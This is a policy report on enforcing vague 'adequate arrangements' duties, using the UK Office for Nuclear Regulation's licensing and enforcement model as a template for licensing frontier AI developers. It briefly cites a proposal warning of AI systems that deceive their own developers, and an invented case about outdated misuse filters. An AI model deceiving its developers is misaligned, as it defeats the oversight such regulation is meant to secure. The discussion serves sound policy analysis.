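# Enforcing vague adequacy duties against well-resourced AI developers

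## Adequacy duties and the nuclear licensing model

An adequacy duty is a legal duty to do something "adequately", "appropriately" or "reasonably", without specifying how. British law contains many such duties, and some of the least detailed apply to the nuclear industry. A company that runs a nuclear installation in Great Britain must make "adequate arrangements" for emergencies, training, maintenance and many other matters, and it largely decides what those arrangements will be. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), the statutory regulator, then judges whether they are good enough and can take enforcement action if they are not.

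Campaigners and some AI executives have called for a comparable licence for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Such a licence would achieve little if the regulator could not enforce a duty this vague against a company with the money and will to fight it.

### An adequacy duty beside a prescriptive rule

The nuclear duties are licence conditions (LCs) that ONR attaches to the nuclear site licence, which a company must hold to run a nuclear installation. ONR's *Licence condition handbook* (2017) contains the full text of the 36 standard conditions. Under LC 11, the licensee must "make and implement adequate arrangements for dealing with any accident or emergency". The condition does not fix how many people must be on call or how fast they must respond. The licensee must also rehearse its arrangements, and it decides how often unless ONR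 has specified this.

Unlike LC 11, LC 13(4) sets specific requirements. The licensee must appoint at least seven people to a nuclear safety committee, including at least one who is independent of the licensee's operation. At least five members must attend each meeting, again including an independent one. An inspector can check all of this from an attendance list, and any dispute would be about who attended. Under LC 11, the inspector and the licensee may agree on every fact and still disagree about whether the licensee has breached the condition.

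ONR makes the same distinction in a guide for its inspectors, *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*. Goal-based duties are qualitative, usually contain some test of reasonableness, and let the company choose its method. Prescriptive duties set a definite objective, such as a numerical dose limit, or specify how to reach it. Licence conditions often combine the two. LC 13(4) sets the committee's headcount, and LC 13(6) requires its members, taken as a whole, to have the qualifications and experience to advise the licensee "authoritatively". Seven people with no nuclear expertise would meet the first requirement but almost certainly not the second.

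Most of the conditions are goal-based. The words "make and implement adequate arrangements" occur in 18 of the 36 standard conditions, and several others require adequate instructions to people on the site (LC 9), an adequate site plan (LC 16) or adequate operational records (LC 25). Most of these conditions also let ONR call in any part of the arrangements for approval, after which the licensee may not alter that part without ONR's agreement. The duties are therefore less vague in practice than their wording suggests, because ONR can make a detail binding whenever it chooses.

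### The regulator and its licensees

ONR's power to write these conditions comes from the Nuclear Installations Act 1965. Section 4(1) requires the regulator to attach to each licence whatever conditions it considers necessary or desirable in the interests of safety, and section 4(5) allows it to vary or revoke them at any time (ONR, *Licensing nuclear installations*, 2026). The Energy Act 2013 established ONR as a statutory corporation, and in 2014 ONR took over nuclear site regulation from its predecessor. Section 82 of the 2013 Act requires ONR to make "adequate arrangements" to enforce the law it is responsible for, so Parliament has put ONR itself under an adequacy duty. But ONR wrote the wording of LC 11 itself, and it also judges compliance with that duty and enforces it.

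This regime covers few companies. ONR's map of licensed sites in the same guide has 36 entries and 16 licensees. Nuclear Restoration Services, which cleans up old reactor and research sites, is the licensee for 14 of the entries, and EDF Energy for six. According to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *The United Kingdom's Tenth National Report* (2026), only three companies have licences for the current and planned power stations. They are EDF Energy's generating arm, which runs all nine operating reactors, and the companies behind Hinkley Point C and Sizewell C.

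States own much of this industry. Nuclear Restoration Services, Sellafield Ltd and Nuclear Waste Services belong to the Nuclear Decommissioning Authority, a public body, and the Ministry of Defence owns AWE, which makes nuclear warheads at two sites. These four companies account for half of the 36 entries on the map. The British government has committed to paying for the clean-up at the Authority's sites, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Nuclear Decommissioning Funding Account Statement 2025-2026*. EDF Energy's parent, Électricité de France, belongs to the French state. Private licensees such as BAE, Rolls-Royce Submarines and GE Healthcare are well resourced, but the first two hold their licences for work on the Royal Navy's submarines, so the state is their customer. All licensees pay for their own regulation, because section 24A of the 1965 Act allows ONR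 to recover its costs from them.

These companies mostly comply, by the regulator's own account. ONR's *Chief Nuclear Inspector's annual report on Great Britain's nuclear industry* (2025) states that most inspections in 2024/25 confirmed good compliance. But a cooperative licensee can still fall short for years. ONR's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025/26* (2026) lists old fuel ponds and waste silos at Sellafield under "significantly enhanced" regulatory attention, and ONR moved Hartlepool power station to the same level during that year.

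### ALARP, safety cases and relevant good practice

Three concepts give the word "adequate" most of its practical content.

The oldest is ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable". Statutes use a near-equivalent, "so far as is reasonably practicable", and sections 2 and 3 of the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 impose that duty on employers to protect their workers and everybody else. The Court of Appeal settled the phrase's meaning in *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949). An employer may leave out a further precaution only if the sacrifice it requires, in money, time or trouble, is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. This is stricter than a break-even calculation, because a measure that costs somewhat more than the harm it prevents is still compulsory.

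ONR reduces the test to asking the company what more it could do and why it should not do it. Cost-benefit analysis can support the answer, but the judgement is mainly qualitative. Inspectors disregard whether the company can afford the measure and apply the same standard whatever its size or resources. A struggling firm therefore cannot use a lack of money as an excuse. For a frontier developer, it would also mean that wealth alone does not raise the standard.

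Strictly speaking, ALARP governs only duties that contain the words "reasonably practicable", and most of the "adequate arrangements" conditions do not. The safety case links ALARP to these conditions. ONR's *Safety cases* defines it as a structured argument, supported by evidence, to justify nuclear safety at each stage of an installation's life. LC 14 requires arrangements for producing safety cases, and LC 15 requires arrangements for reviewing them. LC 23 requires an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety, and ONR expects that case to show, among other things, that risks are ALARP. The company owns the safety case and must make the argument, which ONR assesses. In ONR's view, a good safety case also identifies where the design is weak, the evidence uncertain and the analysis optimistic.

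LC 23 also helps enforcement by deriving closed duties from the open one. The safety case must identify the limits and conditions that safe operation depends on, which LC 23 calls "operating rules", and the licensee must keep to them at all times. If a licensee argues that a vessel is safe below a certain pressure, it is then bound by a figure it supplied itself, and an inspector can check that figure about as easily as the number of people on a committee.

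Relevant good practice is the benchmark for judging such arguments. It consists of the recognised standards and methods that normally reduce risk to the legally required level in similar circumstances. ONR developed the concept mainly for ALARP but also applies it to words such as "adequate" and "suitable and sufficient". "Good" means good enough, and inspectors should not normally ask for the best practice available.

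ONR ranks the sources of good practice by the weight they would probably carry in court. Approved codes of practice rank highest because, under section 79 of the Energy Act 2013, a defendant who did not follow a relevant code must prove that it complied in some other way. The regulator's published guidance ranks next, followed by standards from other government departments, international bodies and professional institutes, and finally well-established but unwritten industry practice.

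Relevant good practice is not itself legally binding. A company may depart from it if it can show that it has still met the underlying duty, though ONR does not usually accept less protection than current good practice gives. Good practice is also less useful for more novel activities, where ONR treats it only as a starting point and expects the company to argue more fully from first principles. An operator of gas-cooled reactors that have run for decades will seldom have to make such an argument, but a frontier AI developer could have to make one for a new model several times a year.

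### Why regulators leave the duty open, and what it costs

The usual defence of goal-based duties is that the operator knows its plant better than the regulator does. The same 36 standard conditions also have to cover a power reactor, a fuel factory, a naval dockyard and a repository for low-level waste, and a rule precise enough to be useful at one would probably be wrong at another. ONR argues that open conditions let each licensee develop arrangements in proportion to its own hazards. The licence text can also stay the same when relevant good practice changes because engineers have learned more about a hazard or a better control has become available.

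A less obvious reason for setting goals is that they leave responsibility for safety with the licensee, as ONR's *Enforcement Policy Statement* (2020) states explicitly. If the regulator instead prescribes the method, a company that followed it can defend itself after an accident by saying it did what the regulator required.

This model leaves the company uncertain and gives the inspector discretion. A licensee cannot tell from LC 11 alone whether it complies. It can read the guidance and talk to its inspector, but if they disagree about what is reasonably practicable, only a court can settle the matter. ONR concedes that consistency "is not a simple matter", since inspectors have to allow for many variables, including the company's attitude and competence. ONR publishes an Enforcement Management Model to constrain these judgements, but two companies with the same shortfall may still be treated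 differently. That is sensible if one of them is clearly going to fix the problem unprompted, but a hostile litigant could quote ONR's concession about consistency in court.

Long use has not removed the uncertainty either. In November 2025, 76 years after *Edwards*, ministers were still issuing principles for applying ALARP in the nuclear industry, in the UK government's *Ways of Working* (2025). ONR reports that during 2025/26 it worked with its stakeholders on applying the test more proportionately and cutting unnecessary burden. If a few companies and a specialist regulator that have dealt with one another for decades still need help to agree on how much is enough, newcomers should expect to need more help.

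### Licensing frontier AI on the nuclear model

The best-known call for AI licences came from Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, who asked for a federal agency to license the creation of AI models above a certain capability threshold. *How AI Can Be Regulated Like Nuclear Energy* likens the idea to the licences that ONR and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission grant to nuclear operators. The comparison does not depend on a belief in AI catastrophe, since the essay treats the extinction risk behind many such proposals as hypothetical and unproven. It also notes that critics regard licensing as anti-competitive.

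ControlAI, a campaign group that does take extinction risk seriously, has drafted a scheme in more detail. Its American version would require a training licence for any model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), and cites existing industrial safety boards as examples to follow. Its parallel British proposal adds a compute licence for data centres and cloud providers above 10^17 operations per second, and an application licence for firms that build on a licensed model. ONR licenses a named company to use a defined piece of land, and the hazard stays there, whereas ControlAI would license training runs, computing capacity and products, which a company can move or divide up far more easily than a reactor.

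Others make similar arguments without the nuclear comparison. Ritchie's *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* argues that Britain should place requirements directly on frontier companies because they have the expertise and the means to meet them. This resembles the nuclear argument that the operator knows its plant. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposes regulating frontier risks before harm occurs, citing systems that may act with unprecedented autonomy, deceive their own developers or enable large cyberattacks and biological weapons. It estimates that five to ten companies in the United States are each spending hundreds of millions or billions of dollars to produce such systems.

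In headcount, then, a frontier AI regulator would be in much the same position as ONR. It could know every company it regulated and send inspectors who stayed long enough to understand the work. The rest of ONR's position is harder to reproduce, because frontier developers are private companies in fierce competition, do not depend on a government to pay for their clean-up, and have no half-century of settled practice for inspectors to measure them against. Some AI laws already contain adequacy duties, so the problem exists even without a new licensing act. As far as ONR's inspection results can show, the nuclear duty works among a few companies that mostly cooperate, but it is unclear whether it would work against rich ones that are ready to sue.

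## How an inspector decides that arrangements are inadequate

A company that sued over an adequacy duty would usually be contesting one inspector's judgement that its arrangements fell short. ONR inspectors reach that judgement with the help of the *Enforcement Management Model (EMM)*, an internal ONR guide now at issue 5.6 (December 2025). They start from their findings and work towards an enforcement action, which may be advice, an enforcement letter, a binding notice or direction, or a recommendation to consider prosecution.

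ONR inherited the idea from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), its former parent and the regulator for most British workplaces. It used HSE's version from 2014 until 2018, when Mark Foy, then Chief Nuclear Inspector, replaced it. In *ONR Enforcement Management Model*, Foy (2018) told local stakeholder groups that HSE's version did not cover the full range of ONR's powers or the particular hazards of the nuclear industry. He added that ONR had tried the new model on many past cases and the indicated level of enforcement had consistently been the same.

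### Immediate danger and the risk level

An inspector who believes that an activity carries a risk of serious personal injury deals with that risk first. A spoken instruction is usually enough. If the danger remains, the inspector serves a prohibition notice, which stops the activity. The inspector can delay the notice's effect if stopping abruptly would itself be dangerous. ONR can also direct a licensee to shut down a plant under LC 31. An inspector who is unsure what to do should ask a specialist, but need not wait if none is available.

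Once the danger is under control, the inspector rates the underlying shortfall on two scales, one for the consequences and one for the company's controls. The two ratings together give the risk level.

| Actual or potential consequences | Controls acceptable | Controls weakened | Controls absent or inadequate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious | Nominal | Substantial | Extreme |
| Significant | Nominal | Moderate | Substantial |
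| Minor | Nominal | Nominal | Moderate |

"Serious" consequences include death, major injury, significant radiation exposure of the public and significant civil disruption. The rating covers what could have happened as well as what did. ONR gives some numerical examples, such as a whole-body radiation dose above 100 millisieverts. ONR gives no extra weight to multiple deaths, so a fault that could kill one worker is in the same row as one that could kill thousands. HSE's *Enforcement Management Model (EMM)* has a separate table for multiple casualties.

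The controls scale has no numbers. Controls are "acceptable" if the chance of harm is remote and "weakened" if harm is possible and standards have slipped. They are "absent / inadequate" if harm is probable, if key controls are missing, or if the controls do not meet legal requirements. That last test is awkward for an adequacy duty, because if the law requires only that arrangements be adequate, every breach is a failure to meet legal requirements and no breach could be rated "weakened". The "weakened" rating makes sense only if inspectors treat inadequacy as a matter of degree.

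Some legal requirements, such as the duty to report an incident to ONR, do not control a risk directly. For these, the inspector rates the company's compliance as absent, inadequate or subject to minor deficiencies instead of using the matrix. ONR gives the emergency arrangements under LC 11 as one example. Compliance is "absent" if the site has no arrangements or entirely ineffective ones, and "inadequate" if the arrangements fail in several areas to address the more significant emergencies.

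### Defined, established and interpretive standards

The inspector also considers how easily the company could have known what to do. ONR expects firmer action against a company that missed a well-known standard than against one that had little guidance. It sorts benchmark standards into three kinds by how much choice they leave the company.

A defined standard prescribes what the company must do and allows no alternative. ONR's example is LC 13(4), which requires at least seven committee members. An established standard clearly specifies the outcome the company must achieve but leaves the method open. British Standards, International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) safety standards and ONR's published guides are typical sources. An interpretive standard consists of examples of what a company might do. It often is not formally published and comes from approaches that companies across the industry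 widely accept.

A licence condition that requires "adequate arrangements" does not define "adequate", so ONR directs inspectors to relevant good practice, which it expects them to find in established standards. The company's offence is still a breach of the licence condition, but how strongly ONR responds depends partly on these non-binding standards.

Inspectors used to have a table for this step. It appeared in ONR's *Enforcement* (2024), an earlier issue of the same guide, and listed licence conditions as "established" and whole statutes as "defined". Those statutes included the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, although its general duties are about as open as any in British law. ONR removed the table after an internal review found that it led inspectors to oversimplify the choice. Inspectors now classify the particular requirement rather than the document that contains it, which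 is more accurate but gives a company more to argue about.

### How guidance fills in licence condition 26

LC 26 shows how much guidance can add to a short condition. The licensee may only carry out operations that could affect safety "under the control and supervision of suitably qualified and experienced persons" whom it has appointed. The condition doesn't specify how many supervisors are enough, what qualifies them or how closely they must watch. It doesn't contain the words "adequate arrangements" either, but ONR still expects the licensee to have arrangements, because the licensee could hardly be sure of complying without them.

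ONR's *LC 26* (2025), a technical inspection guide, gives inspectors more detail. ONR treats control as largely a matter of procedure and supervision as largely a matter of behaviour. The licensee should have enough qualified staff of its own to oversee both its own work and its contractors. An inspector checks whether the licensee has shown that its team leaders are competent, whether it has a working system for planning and authorising jobs, and whether workers know the state of the plant before they start. The guide also has a 17-item checklist for briefings before complex or hazardous work, which includes protective measures that are unavailable, changes to the plant that the team must avoid, and lessons from earlier jobs.

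None of this is mandatory, so a team that starts a hazardous job without a briefing has not broken LC 26 for that reason alone. But the inspector can ask how the supervisor was controlling the work without one, and the licensee needs a good answer. Thorough documents are not enough either, because ONR regards implementation as the greater test. Inspectors normally sample one or two kinds of work, look at how the licensee applies its arrangements at the workplace, and talk to the people doing the job as well as their managers.

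ONR based its inspection checklist on licensees' own good practice, earlier inspections and existing guidance. Because the industry supplied part of this standard, a licensee would have trouble arguing that nobody could have known what the condition meant.

### The baseline enforcement level

The risk level and the kind of standard together give the baseline enforcement level.

| Risk level | Defined standard | Established standard | Interpretive standard |
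|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme | Notice, direction or licence condition powers; consider prosecution | Notice, direction or licence condition powers; consider prosecution | Notice, direction or licence condition powers |
| Substantial | Notice, direction or licence condition powers | Enforcement letter | Enforcement letter |
| Moderate | Enforcement letter | Regulatory advice | Regulatory advice |
| Nominal | Regulatory advice | No action | No action |

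A company commits an offence if it fails to comply with an improvement notice, but not if it ignores an enforcement letter. ONR counts these letters as "formal enforcement" in the body of the guide but states in an appendix that they are not. A company's lawyers would notice this inconsistency, though parties on good terms probably never would.

ONR has a second table for requirements that do not control a risk directly. Where there is a defined or established standard, ONR issues a notice if compliance is absent, sends a letter if it is inadequate and gives advice if the deficiency is minor. So if ONR rates emergency arrangements under LC 11 as inadequate, it would normally send only a letter at first.

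HSE's table gives a stronger response than ONR's in six of the twelve combinations of risk and standard, and the same response in the other six. At "substantial" risk, for instance, failing to meet an established standard leads to an improvement notice from HSE but a letter from ONR. The comparison is rough, because the two regulators calculate the risk level differently. ONR's inspectors also see the same companies regularly, so they can check whether a letter has worked and take stronger action if it has not. A frontier AI regulator could justify the same leniency only if its inspectors had comparable access.

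### From the baseline to a decision

Inspectors next consider what they know about the company. Under ONR's model, this can only raise the baseline. Reasons for raising it include serious actual harm, a poor inspection record, earlier enforcement on a similar issue, deliberate avoidance of legal requirements for commercial gain, and doubt about whether the company has the "intent, capacity, or commitment" to comply. None of these raises it automatically. HSE's inspectors can also lower the baseline, so a good record may lead to a letter instead of a notice.

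Strategic factors can raise or lower the result, even below the baseline. The inspector considers what a reasonable person would expect of ONR, whether ONR could justify the decision at a public inquiry, and whether the action would increase some other risk. The public-interest test also includes ONR's limited resources and the cost of the proposed action. A company known for fighting every case might therefore benefit from its reputation, though ONR does not say so.

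Whenever formal enforcement is a realistic possibility, the inspector must explain their reasoning in an Enforcement Decision Record. A Head of Regulation, a senior inspector who leads part of ONR's work, then reviews the record and decides. The Head may choose something milder than the baseline, for example where a site is already under special attention and several formal actions would disrupt a wider improvement programme. The Head must justify any milder choice in the record, and another senior specialist checks the justification independently. If colleagues disagree about the decision, they must resolve this through an internal procedure before ONR acts.

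### An invented AI case

Suppose that Parliament had licensed frontier developers, that one licence condition required "adequate arrangements" to stop people using their models for cyberattacks, and that the AI regulator had adopted ONR's tables unchanged. Suppose also that an inspector visits a developer whose model is already on sale. The developer screens customers' requests and suspends abusive accounts, but it has let a backlog of suspicious accounts build up and has not updated its filters to block an evasion method that has been public for months. Nobody has yet used the model in a successful attack.

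The inspector rates the potential consequences as serious because an attack on a hospital or a power grid could kill people or cause significant civil disruption. The inspector rates the safeguards as "weakened" because they exist but have deteriorated. Together, these ratings make the risk level "substantial".

If the licence also required the developer to review every suspicious account within 48 hours, the missed deadline would breach a defined standard, and the baseline would be a notice or direction. If the best benchmark were a published guide to the results that misuse safeguards should achieve, the standard would be established and the baseline would be a letter. If the inspector could point only to what other developers commonly do, the standard would be interpretive and the baseline would also be a letter.

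Now suppose the developer had switched off its screening for a whole class of business customers, so that misuse was probable. The controls would be "absent / inadequate" and the risk "extreme". Any of the three kinds of standard would then lead to a notice or direction, but the inspector would consider prosecution only if the standard was defined or established.

With an established standard, a rating of "weakened" would lead to a letter and a rating of "absent / inadequate" to a binding order. The developer would probably argue that its arrangements are "acceptable" because its filters stop nearly every attempt and nobody has been harmed. ONR rules out part of that argument when it inspects security at nuclear sites. Its inspectors assume that an attack will happen and judge the defences against a set of postulated threats that reflects how much risk the government will accept. An AI regulator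 would need a similar approach, since a filter that stops most attempts may still fail against a group that keeps trying.

The tables would not apply if the developer were still seeking permission to release the model. ONR leaves permissioning out of its enforcement model because a proposal has not created a risk until someone carries it out. In the version that Foy issued, inspectors compare the company's safety case with what they expect a demonstration of safety to achieve, and ONR can withhold permission if the case falls short. A lack of settled standards is therefore mainly the developer's problem until release, because the developer has to make the case, and then becomes the inspector's.

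### AI safety standards as benchmarks

Under ONR's definition, an established standard must be "clear and unequivocal" about the outcome, though the standard need not be old or legally binding. Few AI safety standards from 2025 and 2026 would meet that requirement for cyber misuse.

The strongest candidate for an established standard is probably the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. Its safety and security chapter covers the use of the most capable models for cyberattacks, and companies that sign it commit to written risk frameworks, model evaluations and incident reports. An inspector could reasonably treat the lack of any framework as a failure to meet that standard. The code is less helpful for judging whether a given set of filters is good enough, because it calls for "appropriate" mitigations and leaves much of the detail to the developer.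 The inspector would still have to decide what counts as adequate.

The British government's voluntary code of practice for the cyber security of AI, published in January 2025, is mainly about protecting AI systems from attackers, so it would have limited relevance to a developer whose customers use its model to attack others. Leading developers publish their own safety frameworks, but one company's framework is weak evidence of what the whole industry accepts. Where the frameworks overlap, for instance on testing models for dangerous capabilities before release, the common practice would fit ONR's interpretive class.

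A company's own document can carry more force if the law requires the company to follow it. Regulations made in 2003 require operators of civil nuclear sites to have an approved security plan and to follow it. For that reason, ONR classed such a plan as a defined standard in its 2024 guide. If an AI law required developers to follow their approved safety frameworks, breaking a sufficiently specific commitment could support a notice at "substantial" risk, even though the developer wrote the commitment.

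A regulator can also publish its own standard. ONR includes its inspection guides and assessment principles among the sources of established standards, although its *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* describes most of the principles as only "a source of potential good practice". An AI regulator could therefore have an established standard as soon as it issued clear guidance. A court would probably give that guidance less weight than the LC 26 guide, which draws on what licensees already do.

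### Whether young standards mean weaker enforcement

ONR's tables only partly support the inference that regulators enforce vague duties less firmly where good practice is new. ONR partly intends this effect, since it stated in 2024 that the baseline should be higher where the law is more explicit. But for a safety risk, established and interpretive standards have the same baseline at every level and differ only in the prompt to consider prosecution at "extreme". At "substantial" risk, an AI regulator using these tables would send the same letter whether it had mature, goal-setting standards or hardly any standards. The firmer response requires a defined standard, and a goal-based duty does not become one just because it has been in force for longer.

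The result is different for reports, plans and other administrative requirements, where defined and established standards have the same baseline throughout and an interpretive standard is always one step lower. A developer with no system for recording incidents could receive a notice if a published standard described such a system, but only a letter if keeping one was common practice. HSE's table also offers more support for the inference on safety risks, because at "substantial" risk an established standard leads to a notice and an interpretive one to a letter.

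The lack of established good practice probably hinders enforcement most at an earlier step, when the inspector rates the safeguards. ONR defines that rating by how far the company has satisfied relevant good practice. Where there is little good practice to cite, an inspector will find it harder to show that safeguards are "weakened" rather than "acceptable". If they are rated "acceptable", the risk is nominal however serious the consequences, and if there is also no defined standard, the baseline enforcement response is no action.

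Under HSE's *Enforcement decision*, inspectors who find neither a legal standard nor guidance can work from first principles, and HSE classes the resulting standard as interpretive. ONR's definition of an interpretive standard relies on approaches that the industry already accepts, which a new industry may not have, and it doesn't let inspectors work from first principles instead.

### What limits the inspector's discretion

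The Head of Regulation's review is the main check on a letter, notice or direction. Inspectors should also discuss the contents with the company beforehand, which lets it object informally. A letter must identify the precise legal duty and explain why the shortfall matters.

Prosecution has further safeguards. At ONR, an Approval Officer decides whether to prosecute, and must have enough evidence for a realistic prospect of conviction and be satisfied that a prosecution is in the public interest. In Scotland the public prosecutor decides. Under ONR's Enforcement Policy Statement, which takes precedence over the model, ONR would normally prosecute or recommend prosecution in circumstances such as failure to comply with a notice, wilfully false information about a significant risk, or intentional obstruction of an inspector. A prosecutor could prove any of these without a long argument about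 the meaning of "adequate".

Inspectors have few constraints on how they rate a case. The inspector chooses the consequence level, the state of the controls and the relevant standard, and changing any one of these can change the outcome. The model gives no fixed weights to the factors about the company. Review by a colleague is optional, and the Head of Regulation works largely from the inspector's record. ONR deliberately leaves inspectors this freedom and tells them that the model is "not a mechanistic decision making tool". HSE's *The Enforcement Management Model (EMM)* likewise calls HSE's version a guide rather than a strict set of rules. One reason for this caution is that, under British public law, an authority that applies its own policy rigidly may be acting unlawfully.

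The checks also work better against overly harsh decisions than against overly lenient ones. A Head of Regulation who goes below the baseline has to justify that decision to an independent colleague, but an inspector who rates doubtful controls as "acceptable" from the start may never reach a baseline that requires a record.

Ministers can influence these ratings without changing the law. In a policy paper that accompanied the *Ways of Working* principles in November 2025, the UK government told nuclear regulators to treat time as a risk factor, to avoid revisiting past decisions, and to move on where further mitigation offers only marginal benefit. The principles include being open to several valid ways of demonstrating compliance and providing a route to a second opinion, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *UK reforms nuclear regulation*. ONR has since set up a policy team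 that runs workshops for inspectors and industry on misunderstandings about relevant good practice. The legal duties and enforcement tables have not changed, but an inspector who accepts the ministers' message may be more willing to rate borderline controls as "acceptable".

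## What improvement notices, directions and specifications compel

When ONR decides that a company's arrangements are not good enough, it can ask for improvements, order a remedy or order the company to stop. These powers come from several laws, and only some of the powers require a breach. The orders also differ in how much they clarify what the company must do. If an order only repeated the word "adequate", a court would still have to resolve the dispute between the inspector and the company over whether the arrangements were good enough.

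### The instruments compared

| Instrument | Legal trigger | Who issues it | What it contains | If the company ignores it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcement letter | No statutory test; ONR sees a shortfall against a legal duty | Inspector | The duty, why the shortfall matters, and dates for compliance and a reply | No offence, but ONR will probably take stronger action |
| Improvement notice | Inspector's opinion that the company is breaking the law, or has broken it and will probably do so again | Inspector | The legal provision, reasons, a deadline and normally a schedule of remedies | Offence |
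| Prohibition notice | Inspector's opinion that an activity carries a risk of serious personal injury | Inspector | The activity that must stop and the risk it creates | Offence |
| Fire enforcement notice | ONR's opinion that the company has failed to comply with fire safety law | Fire safety inspector for ONR | The provisions, the failures, the steps required and a deadline | Offence |
| Direction | A licence condition that lets ONR direct the licensee | ONR | The action required and often a period for taking it | Breach of the licence condition, which is an offence |
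| Specification | A licence condition that leaves a detail for ONR to fix | ONR | The missing detail | Breach of the licence condition, which is an offence |
| Security direction | Regulation 11, 21 or 22 of the Nuclear Industries Security Regulations 2003 | Security inspector | A requirement, with a deadline or intervals for repeating it | ONR would normally prosecute or recommend prosecution |

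An inspector can serve an improvement notice without proving a breach, but must believe that there is one and that it will continue or recur. A prohibition notice requires only danger, so the inspector can avoid arguing about whether the company's arrangements were adequate. An appeal suspends an improvement notice but not a prohibition notice.

ONR expects an improvement notice to come with a schedule, and an inspector needs a good reason to leave the schedule out. A covering letter compares the required standard with what the company did. Before the deadline, the company can ask for more time. An inspector can withdraw a notice that contains a significant error.

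A company that ignores an improvement notice risks an unlimited fine. Its directors and managers can also face prosecution, and up to two years in prison, if the offence came about through their consent, connivance or neglect. A rich company might treat a fine as a business cost, but its executives would probably take their own liability more seriously.

Directions and specifications under a licence take effect through the condition that authorises them. Under section 4 of the Nuclear Installations Act 1965, reproduced in *Nuclear site licences* (2004), the licensee is answerable for any breach of a condition, and so is anyone with duties on the site who committed the breach.

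Security directions are harder to study because the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) seldom publishes them. It issued two to EDF Energy in 2023/24 to force improvements in cyber security. In October 2025, ONR reported that EDF had completed the work and that both directions were closed, but it did not describe what either had required. ONR still kept EDF's cyber security at its highest level of attention because it wanted evidence that the new management arrangements were working, not just in place.

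### How the Heysham 1 notice turned duties into tasks

On 23 December 2023, EDF was returning a reactor to service at Heysham 1, a power station in Lancashire, when a valve failed and superheated steam escaped. According to ONR's *Steam leak at Heysham 1 leads to EDF improvement notice* (2024), nobody was hurt and there was no risk to nuclear safety, but the leak could have seriously injured anyone near the valve. ONR served improvement notice ONR-IN-23-004 a month later. In March 2026, ONR released the notice and the letters that followed it in response to a freedom-of-information request (ONR, 2026), so readers can trace the case from start to finish.

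ONR's *Improvement Notice* (2024) cites two general duties. Regulation 12 of the Pressure Systems Safety Regulations 2000 requires a company to keep a pressure system properly maintained and in good repair, to prevent danger. Section 2(1) of the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 sets out an employer's duty to its employees. The inspector explained in only three sentences that EDF had not taken adequate account of the manufacturer's instructions or of the risks if the system failed or deteriorated. EDF had therefore broken the maintenance duty and, as a result, the duty to its employees. The inspector gave EDF until 30 April 2024 to put this right.

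The page attached to the notice, ONR's *Schedule*, is much more specific. The manufacturer had advised changing the thread on a valve part called the tail spindle. EDF had to consider that advice for every valve of the same or similar design and follow it "where necessary". It also had to make sure these valves were of the correct material and specification and had no other significant defects. Any further advice from the manufacturer had to be dealt with properly too. EDF could instead remedy the breaches by "any other equally effective means".

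The schedule replaced a broad question about maintaining a steam system with narrower ones about identifiable valves, but EDF still had to decide where a change was "necessary" and which defects were "significant". EDF Energy reported in *Completion of works associated with ONR Improvement Notice ref. ONR-IN-23-004* (2024) that it had fitted redesigned parts to two types of steam valve on every boiler at both reactors. EDF used some of its discretion to keep the original threads on valves of similar design in the feedwater system. It argued that these were strong enough and deteriorated very little in service, and it planned to refurbish or replace them in phases.

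ONR accepted this and closed the notice on 25 April, five days before the deadline, after its inspector had walked round the plant, sampled the work and records, and talked to station staff and EDF's internal assurance team (ONR, 2024). The notice therefore required EDF to make a defensible decision about each group of valves, but not to change them all.

EDF did not resist at any stage. In its *Programme of work proposed in response to ONR Improvement Notice ref. ONR-IN-23-004* (2024), EDF Energy wrote that it "fully accepts the necessity" of the required actions. It had set up a recovery team and an investigation before the notice arrived, and it found that their combined work would satisfy ONR. The notice added a legal deadline and an outside check to work that was largely under way. The case is good evidence of how an inspector can make a general duty concrete, but EDF's cooperation makes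 it poor evidence of what happens when a company refuses.

### What the published notices enforce

ONR's annual report, news pages and freedom-of-information releases list at least 19 improvement notices and fire enforcement notices issued since the start of 2023. The true total is probably higher, because ONR publishes only its most prominent enforcement decisions. Ten of the 19 are in ONR's *Hinkley Point C Enforcement Notices* (2026), which covers the power station under construction in Somerset. Nine of those ten concern fire safety.

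| Legal basis | Notices | Recipients |
|---|---|---|
| Fire safety law | 11 | The Hinkley Point C licensee, eight contractors there, BAE Systems Marine, and Nuclear Restoration Services |
| Named workplace safety regulations | 5 | EDF (two), Sellafield Ltd (two), Dalkia |
| Workplace safety law, with no provision named in the annual report | 2 | AWE, XPO Transport Solutions |
| Not stated | 1 | The Hinkley Point C licensee |
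| "Adequate arrangements" licence condition | 0 | None |

Most of these notices arose from familiar industrial accidents and hazards. ONR served one on EDF after workers at Hunterston B, a closed power station in Ayrshire, handled electrical cabling unsafely. ONR's *Improvement notice following worker fall from height at nuclear site* (2026) concerns an electrician who fell from portable steps while changing a light fitting. Sellafield Ltd received its two notices for failing to control workers' exposure to nickel nitrate.

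Of the 19 notices, 18 have a known basis, and none of those 18 rests on an "adequate arrangements" condition. This is partly because ten of the 19 went to contractors, which do not hold nuclear site licences, so one would expect ONR to use other laws against them. But the other nine went to licensees, and at least eight of those rest on fire or workplace safety law.

ONR enforces vague duties as well as precise rules. Some of the fire and workplace duties are almost as open as the licence conditions. In July 2025 ONR's *Enforcement Notice* ordered Nuclear Restoration Services to correct failings at Dungeness A, a closed power station in Kent. The company had broken duties to make a "suitable and sufficient" assessment of fire risks and to have "appropriate" fire safety arrangements. People had used one building for up to ten months without a working fire alarm, although the risk assessment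 recorded a fully functioning system.

The remedy was also vague. Unlike the Heysham 1 schedule, which identified particular valves, the Dungeness schedule required "committed and resourced" plans to review the company's arrangements. ONR had to agree that each plan was adequate. The company could propose an alternative, but it would still have had to meet the schedule's requirements. A schedule like this gives the regulator a great deal of control, but it would be easier to contest than an order to fit a fire alarm by a certain date.

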